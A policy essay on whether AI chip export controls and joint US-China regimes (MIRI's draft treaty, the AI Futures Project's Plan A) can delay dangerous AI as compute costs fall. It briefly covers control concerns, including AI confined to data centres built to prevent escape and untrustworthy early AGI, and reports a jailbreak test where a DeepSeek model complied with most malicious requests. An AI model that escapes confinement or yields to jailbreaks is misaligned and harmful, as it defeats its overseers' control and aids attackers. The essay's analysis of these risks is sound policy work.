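Foreign obstruction may have delayed an Iranian bomb for decades, even though Iran still knew how to enrich uranium. Supporters of chip controls can make a similar argument about AI. Even if the controls eventually stop working, a country that stays ahead until then might use the time so well that the later spread of AI does little harm.

Supporters of the export controls disagree about how to use the time gained. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of the controls. Some supporters want a lead over China for its own sake. Others would use it to make the first AGI safe, so that it could help with whatever follows, or to build defences against dangerous systems that will eventually be common. A lead long enough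 for one of these purposes may be too short for another.

### How a lead in compute becomes a lead in AI

Falling costs need not bring rivals level. In the model that Pilz and colleagues use, performance depends on how much a developer spends on compute and how much performance the money buys:

p = f(i)

Here p is performance, i is investment, and f improves over time for everyone. A small developer can eventually match what a large one achieved years earlier, but by then the large one can do more with its own budget. Training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then, OpenAI had spent at least $4.6 million on GPT-3.

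The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models, C = k ln F + b, has the same consequence. If two developers have equally good methods, b is the same for both, and their models' values of C differ by k times the logarithm of the ratio of their compute. Better methods raise C equally for both, so the gap remains. With the average value of k, a developer with ten times its rival's compute stays ahead by more than a year's improvement in methods.

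In practice, the gap between the leading developers and everyone else can grow or shrink. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest developers are widening it by raising their spending faster than others and increasingly keeping their methods secret. The gap narrows on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement is worth almost nothing and latecomers can catch up.

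Anthropic adds that a lead in compute compounds. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to use chips efficiently, and its best models increasingly help to build the next ones. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. In May 2026 it estimated that the American lead was "at least several months" and claimed that stopping these practices might lock in the 12 to 24 month lead it wants by 2028.

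Anthropic uses Claude Mythos Preview to illustrate why being first matters. The model, which the company gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks, so a year's lead would be a large advantage.

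In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. He thinks these totals are misleading, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. He judged that China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and might later match clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. In his view, the controls would work in the longer run, when a single leading model might need millions of chips and a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic hardware would no longer be enough.

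This argument is about the frontier. A Chinese laboratory that could not afford the largest training run of 2030 might still afford a system as capable as the best of 2027. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner makes the difference between frontier and fixed-capability targets the central distinction in AI policy. Rising costs at the frontier help a government with a frontier target, such as limiting who can build the very best models. They don't help with a fixed-capability target, such as preventing novices from engineering smallpox, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling.

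### How far behind the followers are

The measured lags are shorter than a year. Epoch AI compared the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months. It was six months under a stricter test that required the open model's central score to be higher. From 2023 to October 2025, the average had been three months.

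The leading open models of 2026 were mostly Chinese, so these figures are also evidence about China. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

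*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the newest figure, citing an Epoch AI comparison of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed expects the lag to grow as Washington tightens controls on rented chips and American companies crack down on distillation.

| Measured by | Date | Followers | Months behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
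| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open models | 4 on average, 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, reported by Ahmed | November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7, possibly rising to 9 |

By another measure, the gap looks almost closed. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea found the best Chinese model only 3 percent behind the best American one in October 2026 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. The gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year. But a small gap in scores may still be a large gap in time, especially if the remaining questions are the hardest. Also, only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

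The real lag may be longer than most of these tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, from the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on tests whose questions developers have never seen as it is on public tests. Some of that difference may come from outside hosting companies that run Chinese models badly. Still, doubling Epoch AI's four months gives eight, which is CAISI's figure, and CAISI's tests included two that developers could not have trained on. Epoch AI also notes that the average gap on its index, 8 points, is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

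The leaders also hold some models back. When GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February, Mythos Preview had already moved the frontier much further, and UK AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would make a similar jump. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the next strong Chinese model, did not make one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, found that it performed "significantly below" the newest American models.

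So the lead is probably between half a year and a year, and Anthropic's policies would have to lengthen it considerably. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the compute available to Chinese companies. If the companies lost all of it and their largest runs shrank in proportion, the lead would grow by about five months, at the middle rates used earlier to estimate how long denial lasts. Adding Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023 gives about a year, the bottom of Anthropic's range. Even that is optimistic, because new controls cannot retrieve chips that smugglers have already delivered. A two-year lead would require stopping distillation, whose contribution nobody has measured well, or slowing the growth of China's own chip supply.

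### Spending the lead on safety

A developer a year ahead of its rivals could pause before the dangerous level, work out how to make the next system do what its developers intend, and still build AGI first. Its AGI could then speed up safety research, help to build defences and perhaps help to detect careless projects elsewhere. Anthropic uses part of this reasoning. It fears that if Chinese laboratories were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would release models with less testing and governments would put off regulating them.

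The time available for this is the length of the lead. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction v of the follower's pace. The follower draws level after

L / (1 − v)

months. With a lead of 12 months and the leader working at half speed, that takes 24 months, during which the leader makes 12 months' worth of progress. It has therefore gained 12 months for safety work. If it stops altogether, the follower draws level after 12 months, and the leader has again gained 12. The follower might slow down too once it had no stronger model to copy, which would stretch the time, but its own stock of chips would still be growing.

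Whether 12 months would be enough depends on how hard the safety problem is, which nobody knows. MIRI's researchers think solving it may take decades. Someone who expects a few months of concentrated work on a nearly finished system to solve it will find a year's lead very valuable.

The leader also has to be willing to use its lead for safety, and the United States has no single leader. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) counts three American frontier champions. In Epoch AI's May data, the best released models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of one another, while the average gap between closed and open models was 8 points. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American competitors long before a Chinese one caught up. Using the national lead for safety would require Washington to restrain all three companies,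 or the companies to agree among themselves.

In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, so nobody is using it to slow down or pause. A lead can make safety work easier even without shrinking, because a company that does not feel pressed by a competitor can test for longer.

The leader may not know how much time it has either. Harithas expects China to hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses, for instance by placing large clusters at industrial sites such as aluminium smelters, where heavy electricity use attracts no attention. He thinks the United States might learn of a major Chinese advance only one to two years later. If he is right, a government could delay because it believed it had a year's lead, when it had already lost that lead.

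Even if a delay succeeded, others could still build an unsafe system. Pilz and colleagues observe that even if the leading developers recognise that a model is uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, falling costs will still let more developers build one. They add that the gap between the leaders and other developers could narrow if the leaders put safety ahead of capability.

The leader could give its safety methods away. Other developers would have a commercial reason to adopt those that make a system obey its owner, but they might skip any that were expensive or slowed them down. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking method was used, compared with 8 percent for American models.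 The test concerned misuse by customers rather than loss of control, but it suggests that a laboratory can follow the leaders closely in capability without matching their precautions.

### More chips, more copies

A country that matches the leader's model may still be less powerful, because a country with more chips can run more copies of the model or let each copy work longer on a problem. Under King's projection of the chips each country will own in 2026, the United States could run at least twenty times as many copies if both had equally good models and used the same share of their chips to run them.

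A state with more chips could run more copies of an AGI, which would matter a great deal if AGI did most of the work in laboratories, factories and armed forces. Twenty times as many researchers of equal ability, for example, would probably get further. Running models already strains the supply of chips. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. Pilz and colleagues think that even where models have stopped improving, the largest owners of compute could defend against weaker actors by running more and faster copies. Cheap training therefore spreads abilities more evenly than power, which is the best reason to think that a lead in chips will outlast a lead in models.

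An attacker doesn't need an equal number of copies, however. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far, but a thousand attempts with it would cost about $1,200. A shortage of chips might keep a country from automating its economy without stopping a criminal group there from trying the same attack every day.

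A lead also doesn't help if the danger is one careless project, because the chance that at least one is careless rises with the number of projects. If each project had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 6 percent with three projects and about 45 percent with thirty. The 2 percent is invented, and the risks would not be independent, since projects that share methods would also share mistakes. But Gul describes China as having dozens of strong laboratories, and cheaper training will bring more laboratories, in more countries, to any fixed level of capability.

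The leader's extra copies might prevent a catastrophe by catching the careless project or limiting the damage it does. The value of the lead would then depend on whether such defences work.

### Time to build defences

Toner thinks governments should stop trying to permanently prevent the spread of dangerous AI abilities, at least where the fear is misuse by terrorists or criminals. She compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of it. She estimates that an AI ability often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to needing only a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

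Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears in the leading models and when it becomes widespread an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. To prepare for hacking, they could train the operators of power grids and water systems, build the newest AI into widely used security software, and plan how to recover from an attack. To prepare for engineered diseases, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines that work on whole families of viruses. Toner offers these only as examples, since she is not an expert in either field.

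Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They recommend it because controlling who develops AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and because such controls block good uses as well as bad ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that such control would be difficult, since even nuclear nonproliferation, which had a physical bottleneck to control, took an enormous effort.

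Toner still sees value in delay and would lengthen the buffer by keeping the newest models private and letting open versions follow only after months or years. She would also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with the steps of making a biological weapon. She thinks export controls make sense as a way to limit who can train frontier models, although they can't stop someone from getting eight chips and running them at home.

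Forecasting matters because most defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts. If attackers get a capability six months after it first appears and a defence takes 18 months to build, the defence will be a year late unless work began a year before the capability appeared. If a new danger also emerges every six months, defenders must have three such projects under way at any time. Toner expects that several new threats at once, during economic or political upheaval, could overwhelm this approach.

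For hacking and other uses of general models, the buffer usually ends when a company publishes a capable model, well before ordinary criminals could train one. The leading open models have lately been Chinese, so the buffer's length depends partly on what Chinese companies choose to release and what Beijing lets them release. Washington can lengthen it by slowing those companies down. Anthropic sees signs that Chinese laboratories have begun keeping their best models private, which would lengthen the buffer even if Washington did nothing.

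### Whether defences keep up

Defenders have had their best results so far in software. According to Anthropic, Firefox's makers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. A browser can update itself on millions of computers within days, but a water plant's control system may run for decades, and its operator may be unable to stop it for repairs. Finding a security bug there therefore helps an attacker for much longer.

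UK AISI tested models on simulated networks that had no active defenders or security tools, and attackers faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that does well there may fail against a competent security team. On the other hand, the institute made little effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, and the models' safeguards barely hindered the attacks. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 likewise found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

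*To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes AI that learns what normal traffic, payments or DNA orders look like and responds to anything unusual before a person notices it. Pilz and colleagues note that such a system might need access to sensitive networks or private messages and permission to act without human approval, which creates its own risks. Governments would also have to set rules for that access and permission before the delay ends.

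Biology looks worse for defenders. An attacker needs one harmful agent that works, while a defender has to recognise it, find a treatment and get the treatment to everyone exposed. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a much better protein model could easily find cures for agents that a somewhat weaker one had designed. Training compute may also be a poor bottleneck here. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. A small laboratory could build such tools, so a lead in giant clusters gives defenders little extra time. Toner's measures for biology are mostly physical, such as screening, protective equipment and vaccines, and do not require a better AI than the attacker's.

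Toner explicitly leaves out the case in which the AI system itself is the threat. She is much less hopeful that people could adapt to that, because they have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. MIRI rejects defence-based plans for superintelligence outright. Pilz and colleagues add that if advanced models are hard to control, the leader may be unable to rely on its own models for defence.

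### When delay is enough

A delay can be enough if the fear is that an authoritarian government will get powerful AI first. The leader has to stay ahead through the period that matters and turn its lead into lasting advantages, such as better security, stronger alliances or a much larger stock of chips for running models. Anthropic describes a continuing contest with no finish line, so the leader would have to keep renewing its lead as long as the rival remained a threat.

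A delay is enough to protect against misuse if the warning time plus the lag is longer than the time needed to build a defence, and if the defence still works once attackers have equally good models. Ordinary hacking may meet both conditions if operators of old equipment start early. Engineered pandemics meet them only if physical precautions are in place before the ability to create them spreads, because better AI alone probably won't protect people afterwards.

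An uncontrollable superintelligence is the hardest case. The leading developers would have to solve the safety problem within a lead of perhaps a year, and hold back until they had. Then every later builder would have to adopt the solution, or someone would have to stop those who refused. If the solution were cheap and made systems more useful, most builders might adopt it voluntarily. If it were expensive, the leader would need either defences that could contain others' superintelligent systems or help from governments that could shut them down.

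## Whether a joint regime would outlast falling costs

If Washington and Beijing both agreed to police their own laboratories, each would bring records and police powers that outsiders lack. But the compute needed for a given capability would keep falling, so the projects they were looking for would get smaller every year. A threefold yearly fall would shrink a 100,000-chip task to about 140 chips in six years, which would hide it from foreign satellites and make it hard for the regime's own inspectors to find.

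The table starts from the same 100,000-chip task and shows how long it would take until the task needed only 1,000 chips, about one hall in a data centre, and until it needed only 16 chips.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Until 1,000 chips are enough | Until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 10 years | 19 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 8 years |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 10× | 2 years | 3.8 years |

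The last column is probably too pessimistic, because Gundlach and colleagues found that small clusters gain less from better methods. Even so, a regime that controls only chips would work for a limited time. To keep the task above 1,000 chips for eleven years, governments would have to limit the yearly fall in the number of chips needed to about 1.5-fold. For thirty years, the limit would be about 1.17-fold, or some 14 percent a year. A joint regime therefore needs a policy on research as well as on chips, and the two most detailed proposals, from MIRI and the AI Futures Project, have nearly opposite research policies.

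### MIRI's draft agreement

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring only for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit is below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10²⁴). People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

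To enforce the limits, the coalition would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At half their 8-bit peak, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the upper limit:

16 × 1.979×10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6×10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ 1.6×10¹⁶ ≈ 6.3×10⁷ seconds, or two years

The 16-chip rule protects the lower limit much less, because the same chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week. Between the two limits, the coalition would depend on developers or others to report runs. That seems tolerable with present methods, since 10²² FLOP is only five times what OpenAI used for GPT-2.

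A joint regime would not stay tolerable if training methods kept improving. After five years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP today, which is twelve times GPT-4's training compute. To hold capability constant, the coalition would have to cut its limits by two-thirds every year, and the 16-chip allowance would shrink to a single H100 in two and a half years. A top gaming graphics card has roughly a third of an H100's arithmetic speed, so the allowance would fall to one such card about a year later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

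The treaty proposal calls for stopping research that makes training cheaper, partly because progress is uneven. It cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. A similar discovery under the treaty would let 16 chips do the work of about 115, perhaps with little warning. An entirely different kind of AI, such as the one Byrnes expects, might need so little compute that no chip limit would help.

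The ban would cover research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines verification, but would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned work. Governments would watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Developers could use only approved methods in monitored training runs, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

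Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty leaves a short breakout time (the time a state would need to build superintelligence after openly abandoning the rules) because the state's chips would still exist. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the AI services it already uses. They also concede that the treaty may not last as long as the danger. Leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a hidden project and ending the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

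### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) describes a US-Chinese deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes how it works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments first take joint control of new chips, which is fairly easy because few factories make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them to licensed data centres where each side can audit the other. The group estimates that the governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. After a temporary halt, companies resume training models under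 a capability limit, which both countries raise at the same pace until the pause at the level of top human experts.

Unlike MIRI's treaty, Plan A lets compute grow enormously. The two governments try to make most progress come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips and a hidden project cannot copy a data centre. Among algorithmic improvements, they favour those that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks or software built around particular hardware.

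Almost all AI research also becomes public, except model weights and some training data. Companies would have less reason to spend money looking for new methods, since competitors would see them at once.

AI Futures Project expects the deal to break down eventually. Alexander cites the START treaties, which lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which by his count barely survived two years. He also fears that whoever holds the 1.5 percent of chips nobody found would catch up, which the group calculates would take more than a decade. He writes that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous system, "trustless deals become impossible", because anyone could be hiding a few machines.

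The plan therefore has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. It relies mainly on AI systems of top human ability to work on making superintelligence safe, while confined to data centres designed to prevent their escape. Scher and colleagues think this is an irresponsible gamble because early AGI may not be able to solve the problem, and developers may not be able to trust or control it while it tries.

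The growth in compute also makes a breakdown more dangerous. A follow-up post on further work, also titled *Plan A*, cites a criticism by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder". If the rules collapsed, companies or governments could quickly use the chips for the research the rules had held back. To address this, Plan A would put each side's newest data centres where the other could destroy them, so that a government would risk losing its chips by breaking the deal. This is a form of the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed, except that both sides have agreed to be vulnerable.

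### What a hidden project could do

In the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has some 200 million, about half of them used for AI research and development. The figure is consistent with the 1.5 percent estimate if China owns about a sixth of the world's chips.

At the recent pace of improvement estimated by Ho and colleagues, better methods would make up for a 200-fold disadvantage in compute in about three years. The project's estimate is longer, at more than a decade, because a hidden laboratory also has fewer chips for experiments and so finds new methods more slowly. Some readers found this hard to believe, since superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario if there is no deal. The estimate is also sensitive to how many new methods the hidden laboratory can read about instead of having to discover.

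The hidden project is very large in absolute terms. If its chips could work as one cluster at half their 8-bit peak, they could complete a run of about 5×10²⁷ FLOP in four months, roughly 5,000 times the limit in MIRI's treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. If a dangerous system takes a fixed amount of compute, 200 million chips in the open do not make it harder for the hidden project to train one.

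The open chips could run stronger AI for defence and for finding cheats. AI Futures Project relies on this when it argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner little geopolitical advantage under Plan A, but might give a considerable one in a world that had stopped building AI. That is a reasonable reply to the fear that a hidden project will let one country dominate the other. It is a weaker reply to the fear that the project will lose control of what it builds, because the strength of the open systems matters in that case only if they can contain the result.

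### Banning research or publishing it

Both plans need algorithms to improve more slowly. Their dispute is mostly about what should happen to the discoveries that people make anyway.

The best argument against publishing algorithmic advances is that nobody can take a published method back. Plan A accepts that a new kind of AI would go straight to any hidden projects. The group's very rough guess is that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, compared with about 14 percent if researchers and auditors lived inside sealed data centres. Under full openness, a hidden laboratory would get most of the savings in compute without doing the research itself.

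One critic, in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, wants penalties for passing on advanced AI knowledge. He also wants researchers to hold security clearances and each country to place officials in the other's laboratories. He cites American restrictions on what experts may teach or publish about military radar and nuclear weapons. He thinks these measures would slow the field drastically, since most advances in AI have come from people sharing ideas freely, and he regards the slowdown as the main benefit.

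Someone replied that such secrecy would not restrain the two governments. If Chinese officials were stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, both governments would learn about an extremely efficient algorithm, and either could run it without telling the other. Secrecy might still keep the algorithm from criminals and smaller states. But the regime exists because Washington and Beijing distrust each other, and it would restrain them only if each was too frightened of the technology to use it. I think this is the strongest argument for openness, or at least against relying on secrecy.

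Openness also helps with enforcement. If nearly all AI development records were public, a company breaking the rules would have to fool every interested expert instead of a few overworked auditors. Outsiders could also check a developer's claim that its next model was safe, which today only the company's own staff can do properly. The AI Futures Project chose openness mainly because it worries more about bad regulation than about hidden projects.

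Openness, though, looks like a weak way to slow research. A commenter who interviewed Romeo Dean, a member of the group, reports that Dean conceded most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. A company might still want to be first with a new method even if others could soon copy it.

Openness would do less harm if most better methods helped only on large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds good evidence, in work by Gundlach and colleagues, that such methods are very important. But a hidden state project with 500,000 H100-equivalents is large enough to use almost any method that today's leading laboratories have found.

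Another commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method, and competitors copying it during the months foreign officials take to notice what it does. If regulators did halve the pace, the yearly fall would be about 1.7-fold instead of threefold, and the 100,000-chip task would still shrink to about 240 chips over the eleven years of Plan A. He would rather dismantle chip factories and lithography machines, since governments are better at controlling physical objects. He expects that rebuilding them and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years.

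AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, and says the same of Plan S, its own version of a long shutdown. A middle option would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips, which one commenter thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The restrictions would also slow research, because researchers need chips for experiments.

### What inspectors can and cannot detect

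Verification begins with compute because it is the most visible thing AI developers need. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the organisation's advisers, describes using compute for verification by controlling where the hardware goes and by modifying the chips. Inspectors have to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners report, and that nobody is using chips elsewhere for undeclared work.

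With enough access, they could do much of the first job now. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, because methods that let a chip report remotely on its own use are at an early stage. Plan A relies on devices that would show each government what the other was running. Alexander estimates these would take one or two years to get ready.

The second job is harder. Because so few companies make chips, tracking them from the factory is more promising than searching for secret buildings, but it works best for chips that nobody has sold yet. For chips already sold, investigators must piece together sales records, electricity use and tips from insiders. The difference between Epoch AI's high and low estimates of chips smuggled into China is more than twice the size of Plan A's hidden project. A cooperating Chinese government could narrow that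 range by questioning dealers and buyers, but Washington would have to trust it to report everything it found.

Inspectors who rely on chips cannot monitor everything. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so the size of a single building will become a poorer guide to the size of a project. Research also leaves little physical trace. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, adds that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles, because states guard those systems closely. He also thinks investing in verification now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

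*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concludes that no single method is foolproof and recommends combining several, so that one catches what another misses. On-site inspections are among the more intrusive methods, and a state's willingness to accept them depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is.

People may be easier to watch than small clusters. In the discussion around a reply by MIRI's technical governance team to the objection that countries would cheat, one contributor points out that few people know how to build frontier AI. A covert project would have to recruit some of them, keep them quiet for years and explain their absence. In the debate over dismantling the chip industry, one commenter put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent. Even if that guess is right, there is a substantial chance that spies would miss a project,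 and it might need to succeed only once.

### How much time participation buys

The formula used earlier for denial also applies to a joint regime. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁹ FLOP when the agreement begins, and a hidden project can use all its chips as one cluster for four months but never acquires more chips. The table compares a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, as in Plan A, with one with 42,000, which is 1.5 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute now available to Chinese companies.

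| Yearly fall in the requirement | 42,000 hidden chips | 500,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.5× | 13 years | 7.3 years |
| 1.2× | 30 years | 16 years |

Denial lasted 2.6 years with the same starting requirement when that requirement fell threefold a year and the rival's compute doubled every year. A joint regime that let 500,000 chips escape and did nothing to slow research would therefore last hardly any longer. A joint regime that began while there were fewer chips to hide, and that slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, would last about five times as long as denial.

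These figures assume that the hidden project devotes all its resources to a single training run. In practice it would need chips for experiments, and chips wear out, perhaps after about five years of heavy use, so the real times should be longer. They could also be much shorter, because a single discovery like the transformer would cut several years from them.

Participation therefore extends the time limit but does not remove it. The limit would disappear only if research stopped completely, which no inspectorate could guarantee, or if detection improved faster than clusters shrank. AI Futures Project hopes for the second, and expects that by 2040 reliable lie detectors and monitoring that protects commercial secrets would let each government be confident that the other had no covert project. Neither tool is ready today, and a lie detector would help only if officials knew whom to question.

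A joint regime that lasts only a limited time can still be worth having, because its members can use that time to solve the safety problem and can tighten the rules as they learn more. The denying state can do some of this alone, but it cannot slow research in the rival's laboratories or search the rival's territory for hidden chips.

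## Whether the rival would take part

By late November 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had promised to stop its own companies from building any kind of AI system. The two governments discussed AI at all three of their leaders' summits that year, but what they agreed to falls well short of the participation that step 6 requires.

### What the two governments have agreed

In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese experts, the Chinese scholar Zheng Lefeng describes the official talks up to 2025. The table also includes the 2026 summits.

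| Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | The first official dialogue on AI, with no substantive outcome |
| Lima, 2024 | Agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Busan, 2025 | A call for more cooperation on AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A planned protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
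| Shenzhen, November 2026 | An unwritten understanding that humans should take part in military decisions |

Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had announced the plan for a protocol. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials raised AI again before the September summit, during talks that were mainly about trade.

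The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. The name is misleading because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems that far exceed humans. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

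Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems and warned against illusions about their differences.

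Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on humans' role in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that they must be involved before either country launches a "major military operation". The first description would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

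No written statement shows which version the leaders accepted. VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any statement released after the meeting. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Trade talks have moved faster than talks on AI. The new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November. Its farm group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The governments do not appear to have announced a similar working meeting on AI after Shenzhen. The White House had promised an AI exchange by November, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took that to mean the leaders' own meeting. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness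 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen says that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early results there could build trust.

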